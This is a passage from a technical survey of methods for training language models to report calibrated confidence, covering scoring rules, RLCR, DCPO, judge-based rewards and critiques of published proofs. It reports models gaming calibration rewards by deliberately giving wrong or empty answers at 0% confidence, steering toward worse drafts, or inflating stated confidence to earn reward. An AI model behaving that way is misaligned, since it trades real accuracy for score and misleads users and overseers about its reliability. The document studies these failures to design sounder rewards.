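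For a language model the difficulty is smaller, because a trainer can sample more answers after the same stated number. Boeken and colleagues supply a suitable loss. If a fraction q of n answers are right, score the confidence by

(c − q)² − q(1 − q)/(n − 1)

The subtracted term corrects for the sampling noise in q, so the expected value is exactly (c − f(c))², which is zero only when the report is self-consistent. This requires all n answers to follow the same stated c. An ordinary GRPO group doesn't meet this requirement, because each response states its own confidence.

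### Fixing the answer first

Writing the answer first avoids these problems, and Boeken and colleagues explain why in general terms. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome for each value of a variable through which the forecast affects the outcome. In their example, officials impose social distancing whenever a forecast puts the chance of an outbreak above one half, and an outbreak occurs only if there is no distancing, in which case it is certain. No single forecast can be right, because a high one leads officials to prevent the outbreak and a low one lets it happen. But a conditional forecast that gives an outbreak probability one without distancing and zero with it is right whatever the officials do.

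The condition is that the forecast can affect the outcome only through the variable in between, so that given this variable, the probability of the outcome does not depend on the forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if one knows only which variables affect which, no weaker condition guarantees that a correct forecast exists. When the forecast has another route to the outcome, some mechanism with the same causal diagram has no correct forecast.

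A language model's stated confidence can affect correctness only by changing the answer the model writes, so once the answer is given, the chance that it is right does not depend on the stated number. This requires the confidence to be conditional on the whole answer, or at least on enough of it. In the earlier example of full derivations (type A) and shortcuts (type B), conditioning only on the type might not be enough, because a number stated in advance might change how often a derivation contains a slip. The 0.90 for type A would then depend on the number.

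A scoring rule may not reward a correct forecast even when one exists. Suppose a model drafts two answers, states a confidence for each and submits the one it rates higher. One draft is right with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.25. (The numbers come from an abstract example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work on decision-making.) An honest model submits the better draft and has an expected Brier score of 0.25. If the model instead states 0.20 for the better draft and 0.25 for the worse one, it submits the worse one, and its expected score improves to 0.1875. Its confidence in the submitted answer is exactly right, but its accuracy has halved, and the false 0.20 is never checked because the model didn't submit that draft.

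Boeken and colleagues prove that if the forecast can influence the intermediate variable in arbitrary ways, no ordinary scoring rule that distinguishes good forecasts from bad ones is proper in every case. This is because the forecaster can score better by steering towards outcomes that are easier to predict. Sometimes the forecaster can also score better by misstating the probability that the checker will test.

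A developer can grade both drafts, whereas officials can't both impose distancing and not impose it. If both scores count, honest forecasts are optimal again, because the choice of draft no longer affects which forecasts get a score. If grading every draft costs too much, the developer can pick one at random to submit, giving each a nonzero chance. Dividing its score by the probability of picking it then gives each draft the same weight on average.

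A model that finishes one answer and then states one number has no such choice to exploit. But writing the answer first only allows the confidence to depend on it, and doesn't ensure that it will. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tests this in models that process images and text. The researchers blocked the confidence tokens from attending to a quarter, a half, three quarters or all of the reasoning, without removing the hidden tokens. If stated confidence depended on the reasoning, hiding more of it should have had a steady effect. Instead, confidence rose when all of it was hidden, and none of the models relied consistently on what the reasoning contained. Such a model behaves more like a blind predictor, even though it has written the answer.

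### Separate rewards, shared weights

Within one response, the model writes its answer before its confidence, so the stated confidence can't change the answer. Over many responses, training can still change which answers the model gives. If the calibration reward reaches the reasoning and answer tokens, it favours answers whose correctness is easy to predict, so a reward for calibration alone can teach a model to give answers that are reliably wrong. For example, an answer that is right 5% of the time has an expected Brier score of 0.0475 when the model states 5%, which is better (lower) than the 0.09 for a type A answer that is right 90% of the time when the model states 90%.

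DCPO, Ma and colleagues' method, prevents this with a masked gradient. Leaving out some details of GRPO, each response contributes

A_r · ∇ log π(reasoning and answer) + A_c · ∇ log π(confidence)

to the update. Here A_r is an advantage computed from correctness, A_c is one computed from the confidence reward, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights. An answer that is merely predictable gains nothing from A_c.

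Ma and colleagues go further and state that, with the mask, gradients from correctness "do not affect confidence estimation", and vice versa. That doesn't follow. The mask decides which reward multiplies which tokens, but both gradients change the same weights. If ℓ is the confidence loss, a small training step of size η on ℓ changes the log-probability of an answer y by about

−η · ∇ℓ · ∇ log π(y | x)

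This is zero only when the two gradients are perpendicular, and a mask doesn't make them perpendicular. A penalty for moving away from the original model would limit the change, but DCPO sets that penalty's weight to zero.

In practice, training a model's confidence can also change its answers. ConfTuner's loss applies only to the confidence token, yet training with it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) measures how much training for verbalized confidence shifts a model's probabilities at each token. The average shift per token was largest at the confidence digits, but most of the total shift was in the reasoning. The paper cautions against overinterpreting the total, because the reasoning takes up far more tokens.

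*Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) provides some indirect evidence on the angle between such gradients. It compares the gradients from a model's reasoning tokens with those from the tokens it writes to call external tools. Gradients from the same kind of token pointed in similar directions, and gradients from different kinds were nearly at right angles. The paper concludes that a shared update is a poor compromise and that each skill needs its own set of parameters. But the nearly right angles are weak evidence of conflict, because they mean that a small step for one skill does little harm to the other. Confidence tokens may also behave differently from tool-call tokens, since they depend on the same judgement of the problem as the reasoning.

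Confidence training should interfere less with the model's answers as the confidence improves. Under a strictly proper rule, the gradient of the expected confidence loss is the average of (c − p(h))·w(c)·∇c over the model's responses. When c = p(h) for every h, each term is zero, so confidence training no longer changes the shared weights on average, although noise from individual answers remains. The correctness reward, by contrast, keeps changing the weights as long as accuracy can improve, and each change may disturb the confidence.

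Only a design that keeps the answering weights fixed removes the problem. A probe on a frozen network and a separate classifier both do this. Keeping the weights fixed need not lose much calibration, since ConfTuner kept most of its calibration gain when its developers trained only a new output layer. Small additions to the weights also work if the developer switches them on only after the answer is complete. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) describes a narrower method, which leaves the answer unchanged. It adjusts attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information between tokens, at the tokens between the answer and a yes-or-no statement of confidence. In Qwen3-4B, the adjustment had little effect at the first two of these tokens, made discrimination worse at the third and had much stronger effects at the fourth and fifth.

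### A policy that keeps changing

Even with separate weights, the success rate that the confidence output has to predict keeps changing while the policy is learning. Suppose each training step closes a fraction k of the gap between the stated confidence and the true success rate, and the success rate rises by d per step. The gap settles at d/k, where the two effects balance. If the success rate rises by 0.2 percentage points per step and each step closes a twentieth of the gap, the stated confidence ends up four points too low. Once the policy stops changing, another 50 steps of training the confidence output alone would shrink the gap to 0.3 points. A developer can therefore train the two together and finish with a phase that trains only the confidence output.

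Conditioning on the answer also helps when the policy changes. If further training raises the policy's share of type A answers from 60% to 90%, its expected accuracy p(x) rises from 0.70 to 0.85. A predictor that reads only the question and learned 0.70 is now wrong, while one that also reads the answer and learned 0.90 for type A and 0.40 for type B is still right. The second predictor goes out of date only if the answers change in ways it can't detect, for example if their derivations contain fewer hidden slips. Recorded answers from an earlier version of the policy are therefore safer training data for a confidence output that reads the answer than for one that reads only the question.

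### When the confidence becomes the reward

So far, the policy's reward has not depended on the confidence output. Some developers want it to, because a calibrated judge could reward answers for which no stored solution exists. The average of p(h) over a policy's answers is p(x), so a policy that maximises its average rating also maximises its accuracy, as long as the judge's confidence equals p(h).

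Training a policy on the judge's rating can break that equality. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 to a hundred answers, of which ninety are right and ten are wrong but persuasive. The judge is calibrated on these answers, but the policy earns 0.9 for the wrong ones too, so training does not discourage them. If they are easier to write, the policy may learn to write little else, and the judge would still state 0.9 as the success rate fell towards zero. No scoring rule used to train the judge prevents this, because a proper score guarantees p(h) only for the answers on which the judge was trained. If the policy and the confidence share weights, the model can also raise its reward without improving its answers, by learning to write "100%".

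Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested this in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* with a judge built by their company, FuturixAI. The judge is a network of about 26 billion parameters that takes a problem and a finished response and returns a probability that the final answer is correct. They calibrated it with two parameters, fitted to 1,024 graded answers from four other models, and then froze it. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps on 5,584 mathematics problems with the judge's probability as the only reward, using a form of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. Most of the conditions above hold by construction because the judge has its own weights and receives only finished answers. However, training still changes the policy, pushing it toward responses that the judge rates as more likely to be correct.

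The judge remained well calibrated during training. Over the 25,600 answers the policy produced, the judge's ECE was 0.074, and its average rating stayed four to six points below the policy's true accuracy. A second judge, built on the same underlying model but with ratings taken from the model's ordinary token probabilities, had an ECE of 0.141. The policy's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for a policy trained with the answer key and 72.8% for one trained on random rewards.

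The calibration failed on hard problems in another run, where the policy trained only on the 1,758 problems it had solved in at most three of eight attempts. The judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right. The policy does not seem to have learned to fool the judge, since the share of wrong answers that passed as correct stayed at 9–10% throughout. The change of questions is a more likely cause. The answers used for calibration were right 36% of the time. If the only difference on the hard problems were the lower share of right answers, then by Bayes' rule an answer the judge rated 0.50 would have a 0.27 probability of being right. The same reasoning could also explain the slight underconfidence in the main run, where the policy was right more often than the four models had been. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose recalibrating on about a hundred graded answers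 to hard problems. On code, this cut the judge's ECE from 0.142 to 0.090.

The main run is encouraging, but it is an easy case. The judge was about fifteen times the size of the policy, and the policy may have been too weak to find the judge's blind spots in 100 steps. Each reward had only one training run, and every run was in mathematics. Training a policy as capable as its judge for longer would be a harder test of whether confidence remains usable as a reward.

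| Assumption | What breaks it | Does a known design secure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the confidence does not change whether the answer is right | Writing the number before the answer; a grader that reads the number | Yes: answer first, with a checker that sees only the answer, or a probe whose output stays out of the text |
| The answer is fixed first, and the confidence depends on it | Choosing among drafts by stated confidence; a number that ignores the answer | Partly: the order of writing fixes the answer, and grading every draft removes the gain from steering, but neither makes the model use what it wrote |
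| The calibration reward does not train the answer | One reward for every token | Yes: a masked gradient |
| Confidence training leaves the answering weights alone | Shared weights, even with a masked gradient | Yes: a frozen network with a probe, or a separate classifier |
| The policy stands still, or the confidence trains on its current answers | Old recorded answers; a policy that improves faster than the confidence can follow | Yes: a final phase that trains only the confidence, on fresh answers |
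| The policy earns nothing for high confidence | Using the confidence as a reward | Yes, if the confidence stays out of the reward; otherwise only partly, through a separate judge and regular recalibration |

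## One reward for both answer and confidence

A simpler design than the masked gradient gives each response one reward and uses it to train every token. The model can then increase its reward by choosing answers whose correctness is easier to predict, as well as by stating a more accurate confidence.

Suppose the reward is only the negative Brier score. If the model makes an honest attempt with a 0.7 chance of being right and states a confidence of 0.7, it earns −0.21 on average. If it writes nonsense and states a confidence of 0, it earns 0, the highest possible reward. The model therefore earns more on average by failing deliberately than by making any attempt whose success is uncertain.

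Damani and colleagues gave this reward to a model that RLVR had already trained to answer 63% of HotpotQA questions correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero. The model wrote empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, which gave it a perfect Brier score and ECE. When the same reward trained only the tokens after the answer, accuracy stayed at 62.0%, so the drop came from rewarding the answer tokens for calibration. Tan and colleagues saw the same collapse in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. Across four datasets, training on the Brier or log score alone left accuracy at 0.03% or less.

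### How much a right answer must pay

Rewarding correctness as well fixes this. The combined reward is λR − S(c, R), where λ is the weight on correctness. Damani and colleagues use the Brier score with λ = 1 and call their method Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). They prove that the expected reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states the true probability that it is right. The printed proof has sign errors in the formula for the maximum expected reward and in its derivative, but the conclusion is correct and has a short derivation without these errors.

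Take an answer with probability p of being right. If the model states c, the expected reward is λp − L(c, p). The payment λp does not depend on c, so the best confidence is still c = p, where the expected loss is H(p), the lowest attainable. The best expected reward and its slope are

W(p) = λp − H(p)

W′(p) = λ − H′(p)

A model can always lower its own p, for instance by replacing some of its answers with nonsense. The reward favours the best attempt only if W never falls as p rises, which requires λ to be at least H′(p) for every p. Because H is concave, its slope is largest at p = 0, where the tangent formulas give S(0, 1) − S(0, 0). The condition is therefore

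λ ≥ S(0, 1) − S(0, 0)

The right-hand side is the loss from stating 0% when the answer is right, minus the loss from stating 0% when it is wrong. For the Brier score this difference is 1 − 0 = 1, so λ = 1 is just enough, and W(p) = p − p(1 − p) = p². For the spherical score it is 0 − (−1) = 1, so λ = 1 is again enough. For the log score it is infinite, so no finite λ works. Clipping the confidence to between 0.01 and 0.99 makes the difference finite, but λ must then be at least log 99, or about 4.6.

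The next table gives the expected gain from an honest attempt compared with a deliberate error stated at 0%.

| Chance of being right | Brier alone | Brier, λ = 1 | Spherical, λ = 1 | Log, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

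With the log score and λ = 1, a deliberate error has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever p is below about 0.65. A larger λ shrinks this range but never eliminates it. At λ = 5.3, a deliberate error has the higher expected reward only when p is below about 0.013. Because W is convex, its maximum over any range is at one of the ends, so the model does best either to try its hardest or to fail completely.

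The log score fails because it gives an infinite penalty for stating 0% after a right answer. Its infinite penalty for stating 100% after a wrong answer does no harm here, so the requirement is weaker than the bounded scoring rule that Damani and colleagues describe. Tan and colleagues construct a reward that keeps only the second penalty, in which a right answer earns c and a wrong one earns c + log(1 − c). Both earn 0 at c = 0, and W rises with p throughout.

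Tan and colleagues let the bonus for a right answer vary with the stated confidence. They present their theory as more general for this reason, but it allows no new rewards, because adding an amount that depends only on R keeps a rule proper. Any proper reward of theirs can therefore be rewritten as a constant λ minus a different proper loss. Their contribution is a simpler test, which checks only that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when the model states almost no confidence.

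### Limits of the guarantee

The theorem shows that W rises with p, but not that it rises quickly. Since H′(c) equals S(c, 1) − S(c, 0), the slope W′(c) is the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer when the model states confidence c. Under RLCR this difference is 2c. A model that states 0% gets zero reward whether it is right or wrong, so an unexpected success on a hard question gets no reinforcement.

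RLCR gives only a weak incentive to improve answers that are very unlikely to be right. Raising an answer's chance of being right from 5% to 15% adds 0.02 to the expected reward under RLCR, compared with 0.10 under RLVR. Raising it from 85% to 95% adds 0.18 under RLCR. A developer who wants progress on hard questions might therefore choose λ = 2, which raises the 0.02 gain to 0.12.

A higher λ makes the signal for the confidence tokens noisier. Once the answer is fixed, the correctness reward is the same whatever confidence the model states. Suppose p and c are both 0.7. The Brier reward is −0.09 after a right answer and −0.49 after a wrong one, a difference of 0.4. Under RLCR the rewards are 0.91 and −0.49, a difference of 1.4, so the variance is about twelve times as large. In both cases, stating 0.8 instead of 0.7 lowers the expected reward by only 0.01. A masked gradient avoids this noise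 by leaving the correctness reward out of the confidence update.

The theorem also does not establish Damani and colleagues' claim that the calibration term "comes at no cost in accuracy". It compares final answers whose chances of being right are fixed, but reinforcement learning also trains the reasoning, which determines how much the model knows when it answers. For example, one way of reasoning might always lead to an answer with a 0.60 chance of being right. Another might lead half the time to an answer that is certain to be right, and otherwise to a guess with a 0.10 chance, which makes it right 55% of the time overall. Its expected RLCR reward is 0.505, compared with 0.36 for the first, so training favours the less accurate method.

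Under the Brier score, H lies between 0 and 0.25, so a more predictable reasoning method can earn a higher reward than a more accurate one only if its accuracy is lower by less than 0.25/λ. Some users would accept that loss, since the more predictable method at least separates the answers they can rely on from those they can't. But λ = 1 fully protects accuracy only when the model chooses among answers with the same information, and no finite λ protects it across all ways of reasoning.

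### Brier and log rewards in practice

Damani and colleagues built a small test in which the log score should fail. Each problem has five arms with hidden probabilities. The model sees between zero and five random draws, predicts which arm will come next and states a confidence. It can also decline by answering −1 with confidence 0. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 such problems with λ = 1. With the Brier score, the model reached 34.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02. With the log score, it answered −1 almost every time and its accuracy was 0%.

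These results are close to what the theory predicts. If every set of hidden probabilities is equally likely, the best predictor is right about 33% of the time, so the Brier-trained model had little room to improve. Even after five identical draws, the chance that the same arm comes next is only 0.60, which is below the log score's break-even point of 0.65. Under the log score, declining is therefore the best response to every problem in the test.

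On HotpotQA the difference was much smaller. The model trained with the log score reached 59.5% accuracy with an ECE of 0.07, compared with 62.1% and 0.03 for the Brier score. Damani and colleagues saw no sign of deliberate errors and suggested that such errors depend on the data and the size of the model.

Tan and colleagues did find deliberate errors on ordinary datasets. They varied the weight on the scoring rule while keeping the reward for a right answer at 1, which is equivalent to varying λ. The next table gives Qwen2.5-3B's percentage accuracy on the easiest and hardest questions of three datasets. Their version of HotpotQA-Modified omits two of the source texts from each question. "Log at one end" is the reward that gives c for a right answer and c + log(1 − c) for a wrong one.

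| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | DeepMath, easy | DeepMath, hard | BigMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 21.0 | 53.1 | 41.9 | 95.4 | 32.3 |
| Brier, λ = 1 | 63.2 | 20.3 | 51.1 | 39.8 | 95.3 | 31.2 |
| Brier, λ = 0.5 | 53.0 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.3 | 31.9 |
| Log, λ = 1 | 20.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.9 | 27.5 |
| Log, λ = 5.3 | 62.7 | 20.9 | 53.3 | 42.6 | 95.0 | 31.4 |
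| Log at one end | 61.1 | 19.2 | 33.1 | 29.2 | 95.1 | 31.7 |

On HotpotQA-Modified, training with the log score at λ = 1 removed about two thirds of the right answers to easy questions and nine tenths of those to hard ones. The Brier score with λ = 0.5, which gives failure a higher expected reward than a real attempt when p is below 0.5, removed fewer right answers, but it also removed a larger share on hard questions than on easy ones. Models trained this way sometimes wrote "Unknown" with confidence 0. Neither research group divided rewards by their standard deviation when training these models, so that feature of GRPO can't have caused the losses.

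The optimum explains the direction of these effects better than their size. On easy DeepMath questions, the model trained only for correctness was right 53% of the time, so some of its answers must have had a chance of being correct above 0.5. Under the Brier score with λ = 0.5, an optimal model would have kept giving those answers, but accuracy fell to zero. Perhaps giving up spread from hard questions to easy ones through the shared weights, and a model that always gives up produces no right answers for training to reinforce. On BigMath, the log score reduced accuracy only slightly, even on hard questions. A model that can tell after its reasoning which answers are probably wrong would lose little accuracy by giving up only on those.

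The log score with λ = 5.3 caused no visible harm, although it fails the condition for very small p. A developer could clip confidence to between 1/203 and 202/203 to meet the condition exactly. Tan and colleagues trace clipping to a 1966 paper on educational testing by Shuford, Albert and Massengill, who called it a truncated logarithmic scoring system.

The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with Tan and colleagues' summary that safe rewards left accuracy largely unchanged. Log at one end meets the condition, but accuracy on easy DeepMath questions fell from 53.1% to 33.1%. The slope of its W is −log(1 − p), about half that of RLCR when p is small, so a weak incentive to improve may have contributed. This explanation needs a direct test because the drop appeared on only one of the four datasets.

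### The combined reward as a collection of bets

The condition on λ has a simpler interpretation in terms of bets. Consider again the user who accepts an answer only if its confidence reaches a threshold t. We can treat each decision as a bet that gives the model a reward of R − t if the user accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. The average reward from an accepted bet is p − t, so the model does best to state c = p.

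One bet reveals only whether p is above t. Averaging over thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1 gives

∫₀ᶜ (R − t) dt = cR − c²/2

Since R² = R, expanding the RLCR reward gives

R − (c − R)² = 2cR − c²

The RLCR reward is therefore twice the average payoff from the bets. Deliberate errors don't increase this reward, because a wrong answer loses t on every accepted bet and earns 0 if the model accepts none. A higher p raises the expected payoff of every accepted bet.

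Wu and colleagues derived their training reward this way. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1. Answering therefore earns 2(R − t) more than abstaining, and because the remaining 2t − 1 averages to zero over uniform thresholds, the average reward is exactly 2cR − c². They first tried stating a random threshold in each prompt, and turned to averaging when that failed. Averaging also replaces a separate bet for every response with one formula, which removes the randomness of the sampled threshold.

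The thresholds need not be uniform. For a density w(t), the reward is the integral of w(t)(R − t) from 0 to c, and W′(p) is the integral of w from 0 to p, which is never negative. Any density with a finite integral near 0 therefore gives a safe reward. Tan and colleagues also prove the converse, that every safe reward is a weighted average of such bets plus one constant for right answers and another for wrong answers, where the constant for right answers is at least as large.

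This w is the same weight that measured where on the scale a scoring rule penalises errors. For the log score, w is 1/(t(1 − t)), whose integral from 0 is infinite, so the log score has no safe version as a collection of bets. Wu and colleagues cut this density off at ε and 1 − ε. This gives a clipped log score with a reward of log((1 − ε)/ε) for a right answer, which is the smallest λ that meets the condition. Choosing the thresholds sets λ, so the developer doesn't have to tune it.

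Damani and colleagues also trained a model with a single threshold. It earned 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which is equivalent to a bet at t = 0.5. When they later asked this model for a confidence without letting it abstain, its ECE was 0.31, compared with 0.37 for the RLVR model. Its accuracy was 62.1%, the same as RLCR's. The small improvement in calibration is unsurprising, since a single bet shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below 0.5.

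### Paying an adviser whose advice is followed

RLCR also resembles an older problem in decision theory, in which an adviser forecasts the outcome of each available action and a client takes the action with the best forecast. Only that action's forecast can be checked. Boeken and colleagues review several ways of paying the adviser. They extend a 2010 result by Othman and Sandholm, which implies that no scoring rule in this setting can make honest forecasts about the rejected actions the adviser's only optimal strategy.

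This problem arises in the earlier example, where a model chooses between two drafts with chances of 0.50 and 0.25 of being right. The Brier score alone rewarded the model for submitting the worse draft. Under RLCR, the better draft earns 0.25 on average and the worse one 0.0625, which removes the incentive to switch. As the extended result implies, RLCR still doesn't encourage accurate confidence in the rejected draft, so the model could state 0.10 instead of 0.25 for it without lowering its reward.

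In 2020, Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed paying an adviser whatever the client gains. This aligns their interests, but many inaccurate forecasts lead to the same best action as an accurate one and so earn the same pay. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the same strength and weakness, because it rewards right answers but ignores the stated confidence.

Boeken and colleagues prove that adding a small, strictly proper score solves this. Suppose the client's gain and the score both lie between 0 and 1, and the expected gains from any two actions differ by more than Δ. With weight Δ, the score is too small to make a worse action more rewarding, and the adviser does best by steering the client to the best action and forecasting its outcome correctly.

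RLCR has the same two parts but needs no such gap. For two answers with chances of 0.70 and 0.69 of being correct, the theorem would require a weight below 0.01 on the score, equivalent to λ above 100, whereas λ = 1 is enough for RLCR. This is because RLCR's confidence is a forecast of the same event that is rewarded, so a slightly better answer can be only slightly harder to predict. In the general problem, two actions of nearly equal value can differ greatly in predictability.

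The RLCR theorem doesn't cover cases where a developer rewards one quality and asks for confidence about another. Suppose the reward is for a clear explanation and the confidence is about whether its facts are right. A model could then get a higher total reward by writing a slightly less clear explanation that states only obvious facts, so the developer would need to give the confidence score a small weight.

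The earlier remedy of submitting a random draft and reweighting its score comes from a method that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2011. It works for two drafts with known probabilities, but it would be impractical for all the responses a language model could write, because any particular long response has a tiny probability and its weight would be enormous.

### Several answers at once

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write several different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier score over the K answers. Each answer therefore adds 1 if it is right and loses 1/K of its Brier score, which is equivalent to λ = K. With three answers, λ easily meets the condition, and even an answer given 0% confidence gets a higher reward if it is right.

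On DDXPlus, a set of medical cases that can have several plausible diagnoses, this model's sets of three answers contained 0.77 right ones on average, against 0.65 for three separate samples from an ordinary RLCR model. Generating a set took 510 tokens, against 1,378 for the three samples. But the first answer was right only 43% of the time, against 55% for the ordinary model. The reward doesn't depend on the order of the answers, so it doesn't train the model to put the most likely diagnosis first. On MBPP, a set of programming tasks, first-answer accuracy instead rose from 27% to 48%.

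Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, applies the Brier score to the policy itself. If the model gives answer a with probability q(a), those probabilities can serve as a forecast of which answer is right. With the Brier loss summed over all possible answers, expected accuracy splits into two parts:

p(x) = ½(1 − Brier loss) + ½ Σ q(a)²

The last sum is the chance that two independent samples give the same answer. It grows as the policy concentrates on one answer, even a wrong one. Fan's method removes this term for most of training by giving each response the reward R − q(a), its correctness minus the share of responses with the same answer.

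In the invented Serra case, the policy answers 1961 with probability 0.6, the correct 1969 with 0.3 and 1970 with 0.1. After the average reward is subtracted, ordinary RLVR gives both wrong answers −0.30, while Fan's reward gives the common error (1961) −0.44 and the rare one (1970) +0.06. Fan's reward therefore concentrates the penalty on the mistake the model makes most often.

The two objectives have different optima when a model can't distinguish two kinds of question. If the answer is A for 70% of the questions and B for the rest, always answering A gives the highest accuracy, 70%. Fan's reward is highest when the model answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. This lowers accuracy to 58%, but how often samples agree on an answer becomes a calibrated measure of confidence in it. Fan restores the missing term near the end of training to recover single-sample accuracy.

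So far Fan has tested the method only in simulations. In one where the types of problem were indistinguishable, a single sample from GRPO was correct 64.4% of the time, and sixteen samples included a correct answer only 64.5% of the time. With the first stage of Fan's method, a single sample was correct 46.6% of the time, but sixteen samples included a correct answer 90.3% of the time.

Sampling is unnecessary when the model can directly assign probabilities to a short list of options. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that rewarding a sampled option with its correctness minus its probability gives an unbiased estimate of half the Brier gradient. If the right option is known, as it is in most training sets, a developer can compute the score for the whole list and reach the same optimum without sampling noise. The choice of proper score can matter. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* reports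 that on one mathematics-checking task, Brier training pushed a small model's probabilities to the extremes, and the log score worked better.

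## Joint and separate training compared

The RLCR theorem shows that one reward can favour both accurate answers and honest confidence. It describes the best possible model but does not cover how a model changes during training. Ma and colleagues argue that the two aims conflict during training, so each needs its own reward. Damani and colleagues suspect instead that learning both at once helps each.

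### The gradient-conflict proposition

Ma and colleagues base their case on a proposition about a single question. Let φ(y) be the confidence in response y, p the policy's expected accuracy and C its average confidence. Training for accuracy maximises p, and training for calibration maximises −ℓ(C, p), where ℓ is a scoring loss applied to the two averages. They assume that the model is overconfident (C > p) and that right responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones (Cov(R, φ) > 0, where R is correctness). They conclude that the gradients of the two objectives have a negative inner product, so a small step along either gradient makes the other objective worse.

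For the proof, write g(y) for the gradient of log π(y | x) with respect to the network's weights. The gradient of the average of any fixed quantity f(y) is E[(f − E[f])g], so

∇p = E[(R − p)g] and ∇C = E[(φ − C)g]

Ma and colleagues take inner products in the Fisher metric, which measures the size of an update by how much it changes the policy's probabilities. In this metric the inner product of ∇p and ∇C is Cov(R, φ). The calibration gradient is −(∂ℓ/∂C)∇C, and ∂ℓ/∂C is positive when the model is overconfident. The inner product of the two objectives' gradients is therefore

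−(∂ℓ/∂C) · Cov(R, φ)

which is negative. The step to the covariance needs a policy that can change the probability of every response independently. In a real network, which can't, the inner product covers only the parts of R and φ that a change in the weights can affect, and its sign may differ.

### What happens when the target moves

A larger problem is that the proof differentiates the calibration loss only with respect to average confidence, although the loss also depends on accuracy and a change in the policy alters both. The proof therefore treats accuracy as constant in the calibration objective while the other objective raises it.

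Including both derivatives changes the answer. Ma and colleagues do not make this calculation, which uses the squared loss (C − p)² and an unrestricted policy. The calibration gradient becomes −2(C − p)(∇C − ∇p), and its inner product with ∇p is

2(C − p) · (Var(R) − Cov(R, φ))

For an overconfident model, the inner product has the same sign as Var(R) − Cov(R, φ). Let d be the average confidence of right responses minus that of wrong ones. Then Var(R) = p(1 − p) and Cov(R, φ) = p(1 − p)d, so the difference is p(1 − p)(1 − d). Since confidence lies between 0 and 1, d can equal 1 only if the model gives 1 to every right response and 0 to every wrong one. Such a model isn't overconfident, so an overconfident model has d < 1. If it is also sometimes right and sometimes wrong, the inner product is positive and the two objectives agree.

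In an invented example, half of a model's responses are right, with confidence 0.95, and half are wrong, with confidence 0.85. Accuracy is 0.50 and average confidence is 0.90, a gap of 0.40. If training turns a tenth of all responses from wrong to right, accuracy rises to 0.60 but average confidence rises only to 0.91, so the gap shrinks to 0.31. The proof compares the new average confidence with the old accuracy of 0.50, which makes the gap appear to grow to 0.41. Following the proof's calibration gradient would therefore turn right responses into wrong ones. If a tenth of all responses changed this way, average confidence would fall to 0.89 and accuracy to 0.40, widening the gap to 0.49.

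In the proposition, each response also has a fixed confidence, so average confidence can fall only if probability moves to other responses. When a model writes its confidence as text, these include versions with the same reasoning and answer but a lower number. Moving probability to those versions corrects overconfidence without reducing accuracy. A negative inner product between the two objectives' gradients would not make a trade-off unavoidable either, because some update improves both objectives unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

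RLCR scores each response rather than an average, and at this level the calibration reward can conflict with accuracy. If every response states confidence c, the Brier loss is (1 − c)² for a right answer and c² for a wrong one. At c = 0.9 these losses are 0.01 and 0.81, so the calibration reward alone is higher for right answers. At c = 0.2 they are 0.64 and 0.04, so it is higher for wrong ones. The conflict therefore arises when confidence is below one half, typically on hard questions. RLCR's reward of 1 for a right answer is just enough to outweigh it.

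### DCPO's evidence for separate rewards

The experiments support separate training more strongly than the proposition does. DCPO masks the gradient so that the correctness reward applies only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the confidence reward only to the confidence tokens. The training program normalises each reward by its own standard deviation within the group. A response that breaks the required format receives a penalty of 1, and the share of such responses fell from 1.6% to 0.2% within 40 steps.

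Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems for about 120 steps, with its long "thinking" mode switched off. They tested it on MATH-500 and on two years of problems from each of two American school competitions, the AMC and the AIME. The table gives averages over these five benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR, not asked for confidence | 60.4% | – |
| RLVR, asked for confidence in the test | 57.4% | 0.372 |
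| RLVR plus a small separate classifier | 60.4% | 0.271 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate rewards | 57.3% | 0.258 |
| RLVR, then a Brier reward alone | 56.3% | 0.223 |

DCPO and RLCR are almost equally well calibrated. On MATH-500 they were also equally accurate, with both answering 90.2% of the problems correctly and having an ECE of about 0.05, but their accuracy differed on the competitions. On AIME 2024, DCPO scored 41.6% and RLCR 32.8%, but that test has only 30 problems, which each model answered four times. If each model's 120 answers are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points. A run with Llama-3.1-8B is more convincing because the gap appears on the larger test, where DCPO solved 36.5% of the MATH problems, RLVR 36.3% and RLCR 28.8%.

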